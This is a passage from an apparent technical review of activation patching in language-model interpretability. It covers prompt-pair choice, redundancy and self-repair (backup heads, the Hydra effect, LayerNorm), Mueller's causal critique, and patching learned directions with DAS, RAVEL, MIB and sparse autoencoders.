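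They tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Across this task and a similar one with invented words, one bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. In Qwen3-4B, when the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the bad example's operator 81% of the time.

Other tests suggested that the models represent both operators in their early and middle layers and settle on one in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the late heads that resolve this conflict badly. They had matched clean and corrupted prompts, which are all that patching requires, but they decided against patching because they expected many false positives. If an experimenter restores the clean activation of an early head that represents the conflict, the late heads have less conflict to resolve and the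 answer improves. The early head then scores highly even though it played no part in resolving the conflict.

They instead used logit attribution, which measures, without altering the run, how much a head's output directly adds to each answer's logit. They selected the heads whose support for the correct operator over the wrong one fell most when the bad example was present. Masking a few of these heads improved performance on the corrupted prompts by up to 10.3% (relative) in the smallest model, but by less than 5% in the other three. Masking random heads made performance worse.

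This shows that the selected heads have some influence, though it doesn't test whether patching would have chosen worse ones. The early head does help cause the difference between the two answers, so its high score correctly describes that comparison. The score is a false positive only for someone asking which heads settle conflicts. Path patching could avoid part of the problem by letting the restored activation reach the logits directly while the late heads keep their corrupted inputs.

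### Choosing the pair

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible because it keeps the model on normal inputs. Each prompt needs a partner with the same number of tokens and a suitable alternative answer, which is why they had only 145 pairs of facts, compared with Meng and colleagues' 1,000 prompts. They accept noise when no partner exists. The choice can affect the size of the scores, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that it may also change which circuit a search recovers.

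For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise using two prompts that differ as little as possible, because a narrow contrast makes it easier to tell what each component tracks. It also makes denoising more sensitive, because if the corrupted run already contains most of what the model needs, restoring one component may be enough to bring the answer back. But a narrow contrast leaves out everything the prompts share, so it can't identify every component involved.

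To confirm a proposed circuit, they instead recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter noises all the components outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. A narrow pair of prompts would make this test too easy, since components outside the circuit could still supply whatever the two prompts have in common. The wide test shows whether the circuit is sufficient, but not what each part does.

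When a prompt has several key words, Zhang and Nanda suggest corrupting different ones in turn. In the IOI task, combining the results of the S2 corruption and the S1-and-IO corruption revealed far more of the circuit than either did alone. This approach requires extra runs, and the results are harder to summarise because a head may score highly under one corruption and near zero under another. Averaging the two scores would hide that difference.

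Patching on even a wide set of prompts can miss behaviour that occurs only on other inputs. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design harder prompts, which add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the first mention of the two names and the final clause, so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time on these prompts, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra name was "John" instead of "Mary", the error rate was only 0.4%. On the harder prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The original patching experiments could not have revealed this pattern, because it occurs in neither the IOI nor the ABC sentences.

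## The case that redundancy hides causes from one-at-a-time patching

Choosing better prompts does not help when two components do the same job, because if one is noised, the other still produces the behaviour. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this problem to the theory of causation that patching relies on.

That theory defines causes by what would have happened without them. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version, an event depends on a cause if it occurs when the cause occurs and would not have occurred otherwise. A patching experiment applies this test to one component. Lewis later noted that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. So even on his theory, a component that fails the test may still be a cause.

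### Two rocks and one bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, and the same is true of Billy. So if we test for causes by removing one throw at a time, neither throw counts as a cause of the break. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination.

Redundancy can hide causes in a network when a downstream neuron saturates. Suppose its activation levels off at 10, and either of two upstream neurons alone can raise it to 9. Removing either one lowers the activation from 10 to 9, while removing both lowers it to 0. An experimenter who removes them one at a time would credit each with 1 unit and leave the other 8 unexplained.

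Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first. It breaks the bottle, but Billy's rock, just behind, would have broken it otherwise. This is called preemption. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the component that plays Suzy's role and miss only the one that plays Billy's. That holds only if the backup compensates imperfectly, because with a perfect backup, ablating either component alone would not change the output.

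Under overdetermination, an explanation that leaves out either rock is wrong because both hit the bottle, but under preemption it can leave out Billy's rock, which never touched the bottle. Similarly, a circuit that leaves out a dormant backup can still correctly describe how the model reached its answer. It fails only when used to predict what happens after an ablation.

Mueller regards preemption as established in language models but concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Components usually add to one another's effects, so each still makes a measurable difference. The closest case may come from Dutta and colleagues' (2024) work on Llama-2 7B, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues. When that model writes out its reasoning, several pathways add the answer to the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text. This shows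 that the pathways run in parallel, but not that any one of them would be enough on its own.

Mueller suggests that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, one-at-a-time patching would miss components systematically, which is harder to accept as a trade-off for a tractable search than missing a few. Effects in a network come in degrees, but this doesn't help much because researchers usually set a threshold and discard every component whose effect falls below it.

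### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how the direction of patching matters. Components A and B feed a third component, C. Both A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. With an AND gate, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and with an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one input is. The table gives the value of C after patching A. Patching B gives the same results.

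| Gate | Experiment | C before the patch | C after the patch | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising A | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 |
| AND | Denoising A | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 0 |
| OR | Noising A | 1 OR 1 = 1 | 0 OR 1 = 1 | 0 |
| OR | Denoising A | 0 OR 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 | 1 |

Noising misses inputs that can replace each other, and denoising misses inputs that work only together. Mueller therefore recommends running both and keeping any component that shows an effect in either.

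Noising and denoising both miss the causes in some structures. Suppose C needs any two of three inputs. Noising one input leaves two, so C stays at 1. Denoising one input supplies only one, so C stays at 0. All three inputs therefore score zero in both experiments, and the experimenter would have to patch them in pairs to see an effect. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and its neurons form vastly more. Mueller accepts that nobody can test every combination and suggests a greedy search as a compromise, adding whichever component increases the effect most at each step. But a greedy search has no basis for its first choice with the two-out-of-three gate, because no input has an effect on its own.

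One-at-a-time patching also misses a dormant backup. Suppose head A passes on a signal, and head B passes it on only when A doesn't. In the clean run, A is 1 and B is 0. In the corrupted run there is no signal, so both are 0. Because B has the same activation in both runs, patching it changes nothing in either direction. Denoising finds A, but B becomes visible only after the experimenter removes A. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This analogy correctly describes the loss of one head, but it is misleading about how to find the other, because both inputs of an OR gate are active in the clean run.

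### Dependence does not chain

Mueller's other objection concerns sequences of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

Circuits consist of causal links between components, but an effect does not always carry through from one link to the next. One head may affect a second, and the second may affect the answer, yet patching the first can leave the answer unchanged if the first head also triggers something that cancels its effect. Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee the effect carries through. Every path from the first component to the last must pass through the middle one, and the first must be able to set the middle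 one to any of the middle one's possible values. The whole residual stream can be a bottleneck of this kind, but a single head or neuron rarely is, because many others operate alongside it.

An experimenter who keeps only the components that change the final output can remove steps that build an important intermediate result, but keeping everything that affects anything downstream makes the circuit too large to understand.

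Mueller illustrates the first problem with an example from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Marks and colleagues (2024) had traced how the model continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit consisted of features, which are directions that a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations to make them easier to interpret. One feature in the layer-3 attention output promoted the next item in a sequence. This feature had no inputs in the circuit, so the circuit did not explain how the model computed it.

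Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the logit difference, and this revealed the earlier steps. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the second detected lists of numbers, and those in the third detected increasing lists. In a parallel route, features that detected commas led to features that detected commas within lists of numbers.

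The search also returned features for numbered citations, probably because the test passages contained many of them. Mueller labelled the features by hand and calls the case an anecdote. It is also an imperfect parallel to the hiker example, because the original search could have dropped the early features because their effects on the answer were weak, not because those effects were cancelled out. But the case shows that changing the measured output can recover steps that a search based on the final answer misses.

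### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by knocking out the name movers and looking for heads whose contributions changed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well these backups work. On their prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 2.57. Removing all three name movers reduced it only to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Because the backups compensate in this way, judging the name movers by the 11% loss would badly underestimate them.

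The experimenters then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 on average, so the backups' response does sustain the behaviour. But the backups were not dormant as a group before the removal, since they already contributed 0.57.

Gong and colleagues also proved that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can match in activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their alternative is to ablate each remaining head with the name movers present and again with them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows.

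They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The eight heads it ranked highest also accounted for more of the compensation than the eight known backups. Holding these top eight at their intact outputs reduced the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups, which suggests that the published list of backups is incomplete.

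The experimenter must already know the primary heads to use this method, so it suits preemption much better than overdetermination, where nothing indicates which component to remove first. Results outside this circuit were also weaker. Across 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for copying repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest copying heads in only five.

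### The Hydra effect

Compensation also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, using 15 for each replacement, and compared the drop in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to that logit without passing through later layers.

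McGrath and colleagues found that replacing a layer's output did less damage, for most layers, than removing only its direct effect, even though replacement also deprives later layers of that output. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after they replaced attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

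McGrath and colleagues separate these responses with a toy model in which the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component's contribution and $f$ is the downstream response. If later layers erase the contribution, $f = -x$, and the output is 0 whether or not the component is there. If a backup takes over, $f$ is 0 while the component works and equals the missing contribution once it fails. Ablation shows no effect in either case, but only the backup hides a cause, because a component whose contribution is always erased never made a net difference.

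Partial erasure works the same way. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. By the usual definition, 0.7 of the head's direct effect has been repaired, but the head's net contribution was only 0.3. Patching measures that contribution correctly, while the direct effect overstates it. This matters for the Chinchilla results because the MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth. At layer 23 of 32, where a layer's direct effect predicted the response best, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

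### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then measured self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that did not appear as a drop in the correct token's final logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

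Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the result of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

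One source of it is layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a step that rescales the residual stream. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A head that promotes the right answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains gets larger. If only the head and this scale change, the logit changes by

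$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. A tiny change of scale can matter a great deal. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half the loss has disappeared without any other component taking over.

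Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They reached this figure after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they treat it as a rough indication. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

A small set of neurons in the last MLP layer also compensates for a missing head. These neurons erase what an earlier head wrote, and they erase less when that head's output is missing. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons differed between prompts, though. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

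When repair is incomplete, patching can still reveal the important components of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional reduction in their measured effect rarely hides them. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point using McGrath and colleagues' figure, since the remaining 30% of a large effect is still easy to see. Patching may still miss components near the detection threshold and those in narrow tasks like IOI, where compensation can be almost complete.

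### Why a model would have backups

A model never loses a head in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training may sometimes break a component, which would make backups useful.

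Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many layers each refine the current guess. In IOI, an early head that moves the name would also signal that the name has been moved, and later heads that could move it would then not do so. They supported this by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which made the backups move names. The backups also move names on ordinary text with no ablation. However, previous token and induction heads did not seem to have backups, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

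Theory does not settle whether training favours redundancy. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves a result against redundancy in a toy model where three heads could share the work on three features. With small random initial weights and a small enough learning rate, training almost always concentrates each feature in one head. Each head's contribution is a product of several weights, so a head that starts slightly ahead grows faster, and learning stops once the total contribution is right. However, the heads work in parallel and none can read another's output, so the proof does not cover backups that respond to the loss of an earlier head.

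### Whether ablation creates the repair

Rushing and Nanda caution that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment, because an ablation, like Gaussian noise, can put a network into a state that never occurred in training. LayerNorm's rescaling is the clearest example, and zeroing a head's output triggers it most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing the output shortened the residual stream on all the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while replacing it with output from other text did so on 91% of them.

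But LayerNorm does not account for the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues kept the scale fixed at its clean value, the backups retained about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved from 0.941 to 0.983. The size of the disturbance does not explain the growth either. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 whose removal came closest to doing as much damage as removing the name movers. When they removed these sets instead, their method ranked the known backups no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. The control ablations matched the real ones in size and position but were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the change.

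Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether repair occurs when the experimenter uses only activations of normal size. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' activations along a scale, $\lambda$, where 1 is the value for the original statement, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is the midpoint.

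An ordinary noising patch sets $\lambda$ to −1, but zeroing a neuron can go much further. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zeroing it sets $\lambda$ to −2. If the two activations are 6 and 5, zeroing it sets $\lambda$ to −11. Two studies that both "remove" a neuron may therefore make very different changes, which could account for some of the variation in reported self-repair.

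When Ahmad and colleagues varied $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, the later neurons and directions they tested responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these 81 neurons and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons, with the opposition shrinking as the core neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of its range. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the removed signal.

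So compensation is not merely a reaction to extreme activations, although each patch still combines one statement's core activation with another statement's context. It also doesn't seem to require a component that waits for a failure and then switches on. The opposing connection is already active in the intact model, and an ablation reduces what it has to oppose. On this account, a low noising score can be a correct measure of what a component adds once the rest of the model has responded, even if it is a poor measure of what the component does by itself. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this dependence on the rest of the model as an interaction effect.)

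The evidence comes from one kind of judgement at one token, and the researchers chose the later directions because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth. Compensation also did not hide the core neurons. In Llama-3-8B, replacing a single neuron's activation with its value from the opposite statement cut the model's total preference for the right verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67.

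## The case for patching directions instead of components

A single neuron encoded much of the verdict in Llama-3-8B, but other variables may not correspond so closely to single neurons. Later layers take weighted sums of activations, which can pick out a combination of many neurons as easily as a single one. There is some reason to treat MLP neurons as natural units, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but that reason doesn't apply to the dimensions of the residual stream.

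On this view, patching neurons or heads one at a time can fail even when the prompts are well chosen and there are no backup components, because neurons and heads are the wrong units to patch.

### One variable on a hundred neurons

Let $h$ be the vector of activations of 100 neurons, and let $v$ be the unit vector whose 100 entries are all 0.1. Every neuron's activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 0.1 in the clean run, so changing the variable moves $h$ from 0 to 1 along $v$.

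Suppose the output is $v \cdot h$, which multiplies each activation by 0.1 and adds up the results. Restoring one neuron raises the output by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The experimenter can instead patch along $v$, which replaces only the part of the activation that lies in that direction:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

Here $h_b$ is the activation in the base run, which receives the patch, and $h_s$ is the activation in the source run, which supplies it. This patch raises the output from 0 to 1. With this linear readout, patching single neurons is only inconvenient, because the hundred small effects add up to the right total.

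Suppose the output is 1 when $v \cdot h$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Denoising one neuron raises $v \cdot h$ only to 0.01, and noising one neuron lowers it only to 0.99, so the output doesn't change in either experiment. Attribution patching fails too, because the gradient is zero in both runs. The experimenter has to restore 51 neurons to see any effect, while patching along $v$ still moves the output from 0 to 1. Any 51 will do, so two experimenters could restore the behaviour with sets that share only two neurons. This differs from redundancy between separate heads because there is only one copy of the variable.

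Patching whole neurons causes a different problem if they also carry a second variable. Let $w$ have 0.1 in its first 50 entries and −0.1 in the other 50. It is perpendicular to $v$, so the same neurons can carry one variable along $v$ and another along $w$. Suppose both variables are 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. The first 50 neurons are then at 0.2 in the source run, and the other 50 are at 0.

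Copying any one of the first 50 neurons into the base run raises both variables by 0.02, and copying any of the others changes neither. Any set of whole neurons that changes the first variable therefore changes the second by the same amount, whereas patching along $v$ changes only the first. The experimenter could also leave the second variable unchanged by choosing two prompts that have the same value of it and patching all 100 neurons, but only if they already knew that the second variable existed.

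### More features than neurons

Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, but 100 neurons allow at most 100 of them. A network can store more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks and showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way.

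Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero then leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But when the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together.

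When two neurons represent three features, at least one neuron must respond to several features, however the experimenter rotates the axes. Patching along one feature's direction doesn't fully solve this problem, because it also shifts the readings of the other two features by half as much the opposite way.

The amount of superposition depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, which penalises large weights, effectively controlled it in toy models. These models tended to represent frequent features better than rare ones.

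### Distributed alignment search

The hundred-neuron example assumes that the direction $v$ is known. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning such a direction. One of its test cases was a small network that receives two pairs of objects. The network outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs (AABB) or in neither (ABCD), and "false" if they match in only one (ABCC).

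1. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be using, with named intermediate variables. Here, the algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, works out whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results.
2. The experimenter chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, $k$, that a variable may occupy.
3. A rotation, which starts out random, re-expresses the layer's activation along new axes. Each new axis is a direction in the original space, and $k$ of them belong to the variable.
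4. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both activations, and copies the variable's $k$ coordinates from the source to the base. The experimenter then rotates the result back and lets the base run continue.
5. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm to get the expected answer. With AABB as the base and ABCC as the source, swapping "the first pair matches" changes it from true to false, so the answer should change from "true" to "false".
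6. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation over many such pairs to make the network's output after the swap agree with the expected answer. The loss is the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the expected answer a lower probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of a matrix $P$ are the $k$ learned directions, the swap amounts to

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

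With $k = 1$, this is the same patch as in the hundred-neuron example. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "P and Q". Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes P with Q. It outputs "true" when the two activations sum to more than 1.8. With P false and Q true, the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron stood for P, copying its value of 0.60 from a run where both inputs are true should change the output to "true". But the sum is then 1.54, so the output remains "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees separates P from Q, so swapping the first rotated coordinate gives the right output every time.

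In the first layer of the equality network, DAS found subspaces for both intermediate variables with an accuracy of up to 100%. A brute-force search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%, and the neuron groups closest to the learned subspaces reached 73%, where guessing would give about 50%. An experimenter who searched only neurons could have concluded that the network didn't use this algorithm. The 100% is the best of three runs and was measured on the training pairs, so it is somewhat inflated, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. In the second layer, DAS reached only 67%.

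A perfect score doesn't settle what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied the language model BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved, with 100% accuracy, like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation inside that subspace isolated the identity of a word with 97% to 98% accuracy, so the subspace held two word identities rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave results near chance, which is good evidence that this network had stored the relation.

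DAS also needs a control for its flexibility. In an untrained version of the equality network, DAS did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The original method leaves the choice of $k$ to trial and error. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) replaced this search with a learned mask over the rotated dimensions.

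### How the training pairs determine the variable

DAS finds whatever subspace produces the expected answers, so the experimenter's choice of pairs determines which variable it isolates. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built around this problem. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

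Suppose an experimenter wants to find where Llama2-7B represents a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". After a successful patch at the last token of "Paris", the model should answer "Asia". But if every training pair is meant to change the continent answer, patching a subspace that carries the country could also produce the right answers, and so could patching the whole residual stream. The experimenter therefore also needs pairs on which the answer should stay the same. For example, given "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French" after the patch, not "Japanese".

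Huang and colleagues score both requirements and average the two scores. The first is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes as it should, and the second is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. Across all five kinds of entity, DAS trained only on pairs where the answer should change scored 56.5% on unseen entities and 57.3% on unseen prompts. Patching its continent subspace also changed the timezone answer 62% of the time. Adding training pairs where the answer should stay the same raised the scores to 60.1% and 65.6%. Patching the whole residual stream scored about 40%.

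Even with the extra pairs, the methods struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude, though they did separate language from continent. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same attributes, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods. The difficulty also depends on depth. For the country subspace, the share of other attributes left unchanged rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

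*PLOT* (2026) points out a drawback of averaging scores from pairs where the answer should change with scores from pairs where it should stay the same. A method that finds nothing scores perfectly on the second kind, so a high average can hide a failure on the first.

### Sparse autoencoder features

DAS can test only variables that the experimenter has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in Mueller's numbered-list example, need no hypothesis and no counterfactual pairs for their training. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of directions from a long list, using as few of them at a time as it can:

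$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_2$ is that feature's direction. Training reduces the distance between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, plus a penalty on the total of $f$ that pushes most features to zero. Huang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations with 4,096 dimensions. Because an autoencoder can have more features than the activations have dimensions, it can in principle separate features in superposition. A rotation has only one axis per dimension, so it can't give each of those features its own axis.

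To patch a feature, the experimenter computes $f$ for both runs, swaps the chosen entries and rebuilds the activation. The reconstruction is never exact, so it can change the model's behaviour even if the experimenter swaps nothing. Rotations don't have this problem because they are fully reversible. The experimenter also has to work out which features correspond to the variable of interest. Huang and colleagues chose them with a linear classifier trained to predict the attribute. Across the five kinds of entity, the chosen features scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts. A learned selection of single dimensions, trained on counterfactual answers, did slightly better, at 52.2% and 49.8%.

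### Neurons, features and learned directions compared

*MIB* makes a fairer comparison between autoencoder features and single dimensions of the hidden vector (which it calls neurons), because in both cases it trains a mask on the expected answers to select which units to swap. DAS instead uses those answers to construct new directions. The table gives the percentage interchange accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

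| Variable | Whole vector | Autoencoder features | Single dimensions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, questions about colours | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 47 (72) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Carrying the one in two-digit addition | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
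| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |

For the first two variables, if the right answer is the fourth option in the source prompt, the patched model should give whatever letter labels the fourth option in the base prompt. Swapping the whole vector can fail because it may also copy over the letter from the source prompt.

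DAS leads in every row, which supports the claim that variables don't line up with single dimensions. But autoencoder features are also directions, and they do worse than single dimensions in every row. So a direction isn't automatically a better unit than a neuron, and much depends on how the experimenter finds it. The benchmark's designers named every variable in advance, so it doesn't test the main attraction of autoencoders, which is finding variables that nobody has proposed.

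These scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) tested random subspaces of the same size as the DAS subspaces. The random subspaces scored 33% on the position of the right option and 26% on carrying. (Published versions of the benchmark disagree about the carrying scores; those above match the ones Muratore and Mathis could reproduce.) For the three city attributes, half of the tests require no change, so a patch that did nothing would score 50%. An average of 58% for country is therefore weak evidence. In Gemma-2 2B, every method averaged between 29% and 33% on carrying, barely above the 26% for random subspaces. That model may not have a carrying variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

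Patching whole heads came closer to matching the results of patching directions in GPT-2's IOI circuit, where the two variables were the S-inhibition heads' position and identity signals. The best assignment of whole heads gave position to three of the four heads and identity to the fourth. For position, the squared error in predicting the model's logits after a swap was 2.45 with whole heads and 2.20 with DAS. For identity, it was 2.82 with whole heads and 2.08 with DAS. Directions helped, but patching only heads would already have revealed much of the separation.

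*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Only one team entered the track for causal variables, with two versions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. In Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler version raised the average for continent from 75% to 84%, for country from 58% to 70%, and for language from 63% to 72%. It scored 53% on carrying, no better than ordinary DAS. The more flexible version did about as well on the city attributes and reached 81% on the position of the right option in the colour questions, up from 77%.

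These gains may not mean that the new versions describe the model better. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear function can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and they call for more controls. Even linear DAS can overstate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute most of the extra effect that DAS shows over whole-vector patching to its training objective.

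Muratore and Mathis keep the linear subspace but change where the expected answers come from. The experimenter lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change the choice among them, and the targets come from the model's own probabilities. At its best layer, this method matched or beat the published DAS results on all but two of the variables they compared in their main experiments, and trailed by about a point on those two. But it used more data and training than DAS. With equal data and training, the two methods performed about the same, though DAS was still ahead on the RAVEL attributes.

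They also tested how much it matters which source prompt is paired with which base prompt, using the position variable in Gemma-2 2B. Shuffling the pairs lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while drawing the sources from a smaller pool of prompts lowered it by 5.6 points. The expected answers determine which variable DAS isolates, but the matching of individual prompts mattered much less here than the variety of sources.

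The choice of expected answers matters most when the model is wrong. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis compared a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities with one trained on the correct answers. When they patched from source questions the model had answered wrongly, the patched model repeated that wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the first subspace and 72.1% with the second. Training on correct answers therefore partly fits the subspace to the task rather than to the model.

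A learned direction may also work on one format and only partly on another. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with lettered options and tested them on questions with numbered options. When the source had numbers and the base had letters, the patched model chose the source's position on 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base had numbers, it did so on only 45% to 49%, even though the model answers questions with numbered options correctly 95% of the time. On those questions, the model evidently uses something besides the subspace learned from lettered ones.

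## Do different counterfactuals find different mechanisms?

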